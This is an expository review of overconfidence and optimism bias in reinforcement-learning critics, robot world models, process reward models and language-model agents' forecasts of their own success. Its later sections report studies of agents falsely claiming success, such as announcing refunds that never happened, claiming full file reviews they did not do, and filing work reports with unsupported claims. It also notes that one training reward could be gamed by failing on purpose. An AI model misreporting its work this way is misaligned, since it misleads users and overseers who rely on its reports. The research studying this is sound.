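Chen and colleagues' agent has ten critics and uses the lower of two randomly chosen critics' estimates in each target. Choosing more critics for each target makes it more pessimistic, while having more critics in total helps keep the errors even. In simulated locomotion tasks, the agent made 20 updates per step instead of the usual one. At that rate, an ordinary two-critic agent developed large and uneven errors, but the ten-critic agent's errors stayed small and nearly uniform. It learned about as fast as agents that also learned a model of their environment.

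The measured spread includes chance variation in the returns as well as the critic's errors. In a simulator, researchers can reduce this variation by averaging several runs from the same state, but this is seldom practical with a real robot.

An agent can also use observed returns to adjust its correction for optimism while it is still learning. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka et al., 2021) uses critics that forecast a distribution of returns and discards the highest part of that distribution before computing the target. The agent discards more when its recent forecasts were above the returns and less when they were below. Returns are too noisy to be good targets for every state and action, but they can set the amount to discard, because it is a single number and the noise averages out over many steps. The returns have to be recent, since older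 ones came from an earlier policy. The adjustment corrects the average error, but the critic can still overrate some actions and underrate others.

### Critic bias on real robots

Using the lower of two critics' value estimates has not eliminated overestimation. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tests HIL-SERL, a robot learning system that uses this rule. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the robot receives a reward only if the task succeeds. When the operator rescues an episode, the updates pass credit for the success back to the poor actions that made the rescue necessary.

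The proposed correction, PACT, lowers the targets for those actions. At each takeover, it compares the critic's values for the human's action and the robot's action. If the robot's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the full difference from the target at the end of the poor stretch, but only 5% of the difference at the start. It never raises a target.

The table shows the mean of predicted value minus return on these stretches, together with the robot's final success rate.

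| Task | Bias, HIL-SERL | Bias, PACT | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a handle | +0.029 | −0.042 | 85% | 95% |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 | 73% | 90% |
| Pick up an object | +0.019 | −0.107 | 67% | 95% |
| Pick and place | +0.054 | −0.146 | 55% | 70% |
| Assembly | +0.060 | −0.152 | 10% | 62.5% |

PACT's critic underestimates value on every task, and on four of the five its absolute error is larger than HIL-SERL's. Robots trained with PACT still succeeded far more often. Part of the gain comes from a separate change that trains the actor directly on the human's actions. On the insertion task, the full method reached 90% success after 30 minutes, compared with 80% without the change to the actor and 60% without the correction to the critic.

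The measurements cover only successful episodes, which may explain some of PACT's apparent pessimism. The returns also include the human's help, so the robot acting alone would probably have achieved lower returns. For both reasons, the table may understate HIL-SERL's optimism.

### Planning inside a world model

A world model predicts what will happen after a sequence of actions. Robot world models are often video generators that take the current camera images and the planned movements and produce the images that should follow. A planner can try out many action sequences in the model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. The optimizer's curse applies to this choice too, and the more sequences the planner tries, the more the model tends to overrate the chosen one.

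Three possible actions at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences. If they were all equally good and their forecasts had independent normal errors, the highest forecast would be about 4.3 standard deviations too high. Real errors are less independent because many sequences begin the same way. But training a policy inside the model can search much further than comparing a fixed list of plans.

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error in a world model's generated video can mislead a robot's policy. The gripper misses an object, but the video shows the object rising with it. The policy responds as if the grasp had succeeded and starts to carry the object. If the model then shows the task as complete, training rewards the missed grasp, and the policy fails when it controls a real robot.

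A world model may be biased towards success even before any search begins. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamTrue* that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations and contain few missed grasps or slipping objects. Their own model followed altered arm movements more accurately than four others, but before they corrected it, human judges found implausible interactions between robot and object in 48% of its videos of altered movements. They trained a second model to detect such defects and used its scores to retrain the first, which reduced the rate to 6%. The second model can detect an object that rises without being held, but not a wrong outcome in a plausible video.

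A short argument by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, shows why such data may not be enough to teach the effects of actions. Suppose the records contain only one action for each situation $x$, namely $\pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$, the predictor

$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$$

ignores the action but fits every record equally well. Nothing in the records penalises a model for predicting success whatever the robot does. A trained model may still learn something about other actions from similar situations, so the argument shows only that the records permit this fault.

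### Fewer false successes and more false alarms

To fill this gap in the data, Xu and colleagues developed a method called CureWM. They altered successful demonstrations by keeping the early actions and then making the robot overshoot the object, grip too weakly or release too soon, with several degrees of severity. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then retrained existing world models on the original data and all the altered sequences, including those that still succeeded.

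The main tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The model gives each action sequence a value, and Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The table compares CureWM with a baseline that was trained further for the same amount, but only on the original data. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give 0.5.

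| Task suite | Failures scored as successes | Successes scored as failures | Chance of ranking a success higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On the Goal suite, the only one that supplied altered sequences for training, CureWM wrongly predicted success for 239 fewer of the 484 failures, but it wrongly predicted failure for about 84 more of the 1,196 successes. The 30.2% comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9%. Most of the test failures came from demonstrations that the model had seen in their original form, so the result may be weaker for new demonstrations.

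The low rate of optimism on LIBERO-10 is misleading because CureWM gave only 11 of the 690 sequences a value above 0.5, and nine of those 11 were failures. The training targets discount a success by the number of steps left, so a long task can have a low value even when it succeeds. This is one likely reason so few sequences exceeded the fixed threshold of 0.5.

The share of failures scored as successes does not measure optimistic bias, because it counts only cases that failed. On the Goal suite, the baseline's values averaged about 0.60 both for failing sequences and for the successful ones they came from. Even if the values were meant as probabilities, a forecast of 0.60 for every test sequence would have been too low on average, since 71% of them succeeded. The baseline's main fault was that its values did not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

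CureWM mostly corrected this fault. It halved the average value of failing actions, from 0.602 to 0.300, while the average for successful ones fell only from 0.605 to 0.582. Other training data also lowered the predicted values but did less to separate failures from successes. In a shorter experiment, Xu and colleagues added 140 new failures by the robot's own policy, which reduced the share of failures scored as successes from 79% to 67%. But the average value fell to 0.545 for failures and 0.559 for successes, a gap of 0.014. With 140 altered demonstrations instead, the gap was 0.124.

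They also tried labelling every altered sequence as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. This made the model less optimistic on its training data, but the average value of successful actions fell to 0.147. A report of reduced optimism should therefore include the false-alarm rate and a measure of discrimination.

The improvement carried over to a real robot arm, at least on one task. In two tests of picking up and placing a cup, the number of failures predicted as successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. An automatic comparison of images produced these counts and overstated the optimism. In the first test, it counted 6 of 15 CureWM predictions as successes, while human judges counted none. Training on the cup task did not clearly help with picking up a cube.

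Better prediction did not improve control either. Robots succeeded in 96.8% of LIBERO tasks with the baseline and 96.6% with CureWM. In a simulated kitchen, the version with the largest gap between successful and altered actions reduced successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. Further training raised the number to 26.

### World models that underrate good policies

Developers also use world models to compare policies without running each one on a robot. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of a policy in two world models and in a physics simulator. Both world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, so good and bad versions looked more alike than they were.

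Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, found the opposite error. They ran eight policies from 300 starting positions each, first in a simulator and then in two world models. One of these, a fine-tuned version of the video generator Wan2.2, underrated the three best policies:

| Success in the simulator | Success in the Wan2.2 world model | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | −12.0 |
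| 82.0% | 69.3% | −12.7 |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | −18.3 |

This world model ranked the best policy last of the three, so a developer who relied on the model would have rejected that policy. Lowering all the forecasts to guard against optimism would have made these errors larger. The other world model, PrimeSim, ranked all eight policies correctly, and its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 points on average.

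Training a policy inside a world model does not always make the model's forecasts optimistic. Davies and colleagues trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps, and its measured success rate in the simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so it was slightly too low both before and after training. Longer training might still expose errors that 200 steps did not.

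A better world model also makes training policies inside it more useful. Liu and colleagues retrained their world model to match recorded outcomes over several consecutive stretches of video. Training inside the improved model raised policies' success rate on a real robot by 20 percentage points, compared with 8 points for training inside the original model.

### Reward models for unfinished reasoning

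Language models often solve problems in steps, and a process reward model scores the steps written so far. Users often read this score as the probability that the language model will go on to reach the right answer. Such forecasts are unusually easy to check, because a tester can restart the language model many times from the same unfinished solution and use the share of correct answers, rather than a single outcome, to estimate the chance of success from that point.

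Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Know What You Don't Know* to test scores for six language models. The scores were generally too high, especially for weaker models and harder problems. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, one 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 14% of single attempts. When Park and colleagues sorted its partial solutions by score, the scores differed from the success rates by an average of 51 percentage points. Overestimates accounted for 97% of the mean squared error.

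One reason is that a process reward model usually has no information about which language model will finish the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this problem from the reward model's other errors. Let $r$ be the score, $q_1$ the success rate of the language model that supplied the training data, and $q_2$ the success rate of the one now in use. Then

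$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

If a strong model would finish a solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, a score of 0.8 is accurate for the strong model but overestimates the weak one's chances by 0.5. In tests, errors centred on zero when the same model supplied both the training data and the test solutions on familiar problems, but the scores were mostly too high when a weaker model finished the solutions.

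Park and colleagues corrected the scores by retraining the last layer of the reward model for each language model. The training data were success rates from repeated attempts to finish partial solutions to 500 problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10% point and the median, instead of a single score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, using the median reduced the average gap on AIME problems from 51 to 7 points. On an easier set of problems, the gap fell for all six language models, but a version of the measure that weights every score range equally got worse for two.

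Platt-style scaling and isotonic regression worked less well on the harder problems because they apply the same correction to every case with the same score. The retrained layer can also use the problem's content and how far the solution has progressed.

Overestimates matter when a system uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

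$$n=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C=0.99$, a success probability of 0.5 calls for 7 attempts and one of 0.05 calls for 90. If the score is 0.5 but the real probability is 0.05, the system makes 7 attempts and has only a 30% chance of finding a right answer. To reduce this risk, Park and colleagues set the number of attempts with the 10% point, which the real probability should exceed in about nine cases out of ten.

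Park and colleagues tested the rule with a budget of 64 attempts per problem. On the easier problems, the smallest language model got 23% right with one attempt and 48% with 64. With uncorrected scores, the rule stopped after about one attempt on average, and accuracy stayed at 23%. With corrected scores, it used 64% of the full budget and reached 46%. They still used the original scores to choose the best finished answer, since that choice depends only on the order of the scores.

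This method predicts each quantile separately, so the predicted 60% point can fall below the 50% point, which is impossible for real quantiles. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) avoid this in *Distributional Process Reward Models* by learning a single curve that can only rise, so a user can read off any quantile without retraining. They report better calibration than with quantile regression for reward models that already rank solutions reliably.

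Qiao and colleagues instead combine several scores for each partial solution. They give more weight to scores that have proved reliable on other data, then shift weight towards the lower ones. On four sets of problems with images, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.209 to 0.173. Choosing the best of 16 answers by the new scores also raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%, so discrimination did not get worse. But shifting weight towards the lower scores has no effect when all the scores are equally too high. Overestimates made up about 85% of the remaining squared error.

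## Language model agents' forecasts of their own success

Users can also ask a language model agent directly how likely it is to complete a task. The answer is a probability, so it becomes a forecast utility only when somebody puts values on success and failure. If success is worth $G$, failure costs $L$ and the agent states a chance $\hat p$, then

$$\hat U=\hat p\,G-(1-\hat p)\,L.$$

Suppose success has utility 1, failure has utility -1, and the agent gives itself a 0.7 chance of success on tasks where only 35% of attempts succeed. The forecast utility of an attempt is $0.7-0.3=+0.4$, but its true expected utility is $0.35-0.65=-0.3$. An agent that trusts its forecast attempts every such task and loses an average of 0.3 utility per task.

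If the real chance of success is $p$, the agent overestimates the attempt's expected utility by $(\hat p-p)(G+L)$, here $0.35\times2=0.7$, so the error grows with the stakes. An attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds $L/(G+L)$. If $G=1$, this agent therefore chooses wrongly only when $L$ is between about 0.54 and 2.33. Below that range the attempt is worthwhile anyway, and above it the expected utility is negative even with the optimistic forecast.

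### Forecasts before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily as models became more capable in the Claude family, but not in the Llama or GPT families. Most models gave somewhat higher chances to the tasks they could solve. The researchers switched off reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, because those models could otherwise have solved a task before stating their forecast. The results may therefore not apply to these models in normal use.

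*Blind Spots* estimated each model's real chance of success from 32 attempts at each command-line task. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Across the two collections of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 38 and 41 percentage points too high. Forecasts from Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for command-line tasks, were 22 and 24 points too high.

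The identical forecasts suggest that the models may judge how hard a task looks and take little account of their own ability. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this. On four text-based evaluations, large models' predictions of their own behaviour were not detectably more accurate than small models' predictions, and they matched small models' behaviour about as well as the large models' own. Such generic forecasts would overrate weak agents most, just as a process reward model overrates a partial solution when a weaker model finishes it.

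### Choosing tasks when failure is costly

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract was for one coding task and paid a dollar for success but cost a dollar for failure. They selected the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The average profit per offer is therefore

$$\tfrac12\,(\text{share of solvable tasks accepted})-\tfrac12\,(\text{share of unsolvable tasks accepted}).$$

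A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, while one that predicts its own success perfectly earns 50 cents. The models learned the result of each contract they accepted before they saw the next offer.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer. Its profit rose, although the model became no better at ranking solvable tasks above unsolvable ones.

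It could profit without ranking better because its forecasts already distinguished somewhat between solvable and unsolvable tasks, but its decisions didn't use that difference. Suppose a model forecasts an 85% chance of success on solvable tasks and 75% on unsolvable ones. Its ranking is perfect, but it accepts every task because all its forecasts are above 50%. If it lowers every forecast by 30 points, it accepts only the solvable tasks and makes the maximum profit.

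The models' forecasts of success fell much less than their rates of accepting contracts, and still averaged more than 50% after repeated failures. The researchers attribute the larger fall in acceptance to risk aversion, which led the models to decline contracts with a small expected profit. The models' decisions were close to those that would maximise expected utility if their forecasts were correct. This is evidence that the stated forecasts are real and guide the models' decisions, and that bad decisions came mainly from the forecasts being too high.

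### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve as an agent learned more about its task. They tested this on 499 software repairs, asking ten models for a new estimate of their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also rose slowly on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The models that reasoned before acting were no better calibrated than the rest.

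Kaddour and colleagues used harder repairs and found that estimates of success fell during the work. A separate agent built on the same model judged the unfinished work at three points and then the finished patch. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
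| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before any work had started, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%.

Claude's falling estimates gave almost no warning of which attempts would fail, because they fell about as far on successful attempts as on failed ones. At both the second and third checks, a successful attempt had a higher estimate than a failed one just 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude's average estimate fell past the actual success rate of 27% somewhere between those two checks. At that point its forecasts would have been calibrated on average, but only by accident.

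When the reviewer saw the finished patch, estimates of success jumped, from 17% to 61% for Claude. The reviewer sees a tidy patch but not the difficulties in producing it. The overconfidence remained when a different model reviewed the patch.

The two experiments differ in models, tasks and instructions, so it isn't clear why the estimates moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for signs of confusion, which may encourage doubt.

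Estimates made after the work can be more informative in other fields. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested agents that search for information to answer research questions. At the end of the task, stated confidence ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time on average, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty did better than 60%. The study therefore recommends waiting until the agent has finished, then using its confidence to decide whether to start again.

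### Asking the reviewer to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. One failed patch was a single line that added a field to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to search for bugs followed the code further, saw that a later function would leave the field out of the result, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

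The instruction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but it roughly doubled the cost of a review. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on bad patches and by 11 on good ones, so the instruction made them more pessimistic but barely better at separating good patches from bad. Platt scaling of the estimates made without the instruction reduced GPT's error to 0.01, though a constant forecast of 35% would have done at least as well.

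For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, by 16 points versus 8 for Claude and 18 versus 5 for Gemini. No recalibration map could have produced this improvement. But with only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant.

### Agents that report success after failing

All these comparisons used tests that the agents could not influence. In everyday use, the only record of the outcome may be the agent's own report, which is often wrong.

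Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the company's database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using agents from eight model families. An agent might, for example, announce a refund that wasn't in the database. Agents falsely declared success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% of those on retail tasks. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In a second collection, where agents handled personal apps, they reported "success" in 76% of the failures that had an explicit status report.

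The share was only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Independent checks may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that one such field is not enough to show this.

The reports are too favourable to serve as realised utility. Let $q$ be the actual success rate and $f$ the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If the agent also reports every real success, the reported success rate is

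$$q+f(1-q).$$

In the opening example, $q$ is 0.35 and the forecast is 0.7, so the forecast is 0.35 too high. With $f=0.47$, as on the retail tasks, the reported rate is about 0.66, and the forecast appears to be only 0.04 too high. With $f=0.76$, the reported rate is about 0.84, and the same forecast looks pessimistic. The hidden part of the error, $f(1-q)$, is largest where success is rarest, which is also where an audit matters most.

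A second language model that reads the transcript is not a reliable substitute. Advani tried five such judges with several sets of instructions, and none correctly ranked a false success against a real one more than 65% of the time, even with the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing words as evidence of success. A simple program that looks at which words and word pairs occur reached 83% on new tasks. But when it flagged a tenth of the conversations, half of the flags were false alarms, so it can help people decide which conversations to check but cannot replace checking.

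Agents may wrongly report success because they get clear feedback on their individual actions but not on the whole task. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business software and almost always reported success. The software raised an error when a command was malformed, but not when a valid command broke company policy. In a robotics test in *RUIBench* (2026), agents ended 87.5% of failed episodes by claiming completion, and still did so in 81.2% when they were told about failed movements.

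False reports can also corrupt what a system learns later. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built a simulated household robot that stores its own verdict on each task in memory and uses that memory to plan similar tasks. The robot sometimes recorded a failure as a success, so a failed plan could be stored as a good example. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar danger in training, where an evaluator that gives credit for stated success rewards the report rather than the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions.

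### Training confidence on final outcomes

With reliable outcomes, developers can train an agent to make better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence $c$ at every step that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt, each step earned a reward of

$$1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the real chance at that step is $p$, the expected reward is

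$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c=p$. The agent therefore does best by stating the real chance.

With this reward alone, an honest agent with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.84, but it could get 1 by failing on purpose and forecasting 0. Hathidara's training also rewards success itself. If success adds 1, an honest agent's expected reward is $1+p^2$, which increases with its chance of success $p$.

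The outcome $Y$ has to come from the environment. If it came from the agent's own reports, the agent would learn from the same formula to predict how often it claims success.

The main live test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on simulated household tasks described in text. Four versions of the reward reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. A control that rewarded only the correct format left the error unchanged.

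Hathidara points out that much of this drop came from learning the base rate. Successful attempts were short, so only 5.7% of all steps came from them. Average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, which was still too high. A recalibration map could have achieved this part of the drop without retraining the agent, by setting every forecast to 5.7%.

The training also improved discrimination, but by less. In the first three steps, the chance that a step from a successful attempt had higher confidence than one from a failed attempt rose from 69% to between 74% and 79%. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second simulated text environment, it did get better at this in the early steps. A model twice the size improved slightly on the household tasks, but the test set was small.

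### Tests on newer models

The tests on models released later in 2026 mostly cover estimates and reports made after the work. None repeats the contract experiment, the fault-finding review or the training on outcomes. The main evidence on forecasts made before the work is GLM-5.2's overestimates of 13 and 15 points, which suggest that the bias is smaller in strong models but has not gone away.

Agents can overestimate or underestimate their work after finishing it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents that had rebuilt computer programs to score their own work from 0 to 100, and compared these scores with results on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its score, but Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own, by more than 10 points.

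Opus 5 may have done better work without judging it more accurately. Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the tests and Opus 5 about 97%. An agent that always gave itself a score of 85 would be about 20 points too high at Opus 4.8's pass rate and about 12 points too low at Opus 5's.

Agents also tend to overestimate how long they will take. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average for programs it finished in 17.5. If utility decreases with running time, this pessimism offsets part of the optimism about success.

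*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled a simulated robot and said at the end whether they had succeeded. Each agent made three attempts at each of 25 tasks. The table covers only the attempts that ended with a claim of success or failure. Nearly all the others ran out of time or actions. The table treats success claims as forecasts of 1 and failure claims as forecasts of 0.

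| Agent | Attempts with a claim | Claimed success | Actual success | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 72 | 79% | 76% | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' own software | 63 | 78% | 57% | +21 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 54 | 76% | 57% | +19 |

Astra's claims were close to the truth partly because it failed less often than Opus 5, but it also reported a larger share of its failures. It reported 14 of its 20 failures, while Opus 5 reported 14 of 38 in one set-up and 12 of 41 in the other.

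Agents often make false claims about their work when a task is long and tedious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened or took in none of its distinctive content. In 80% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its report. This second share was 59% for Claude Opus 5, 75% for Claude Fable 5 and 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.
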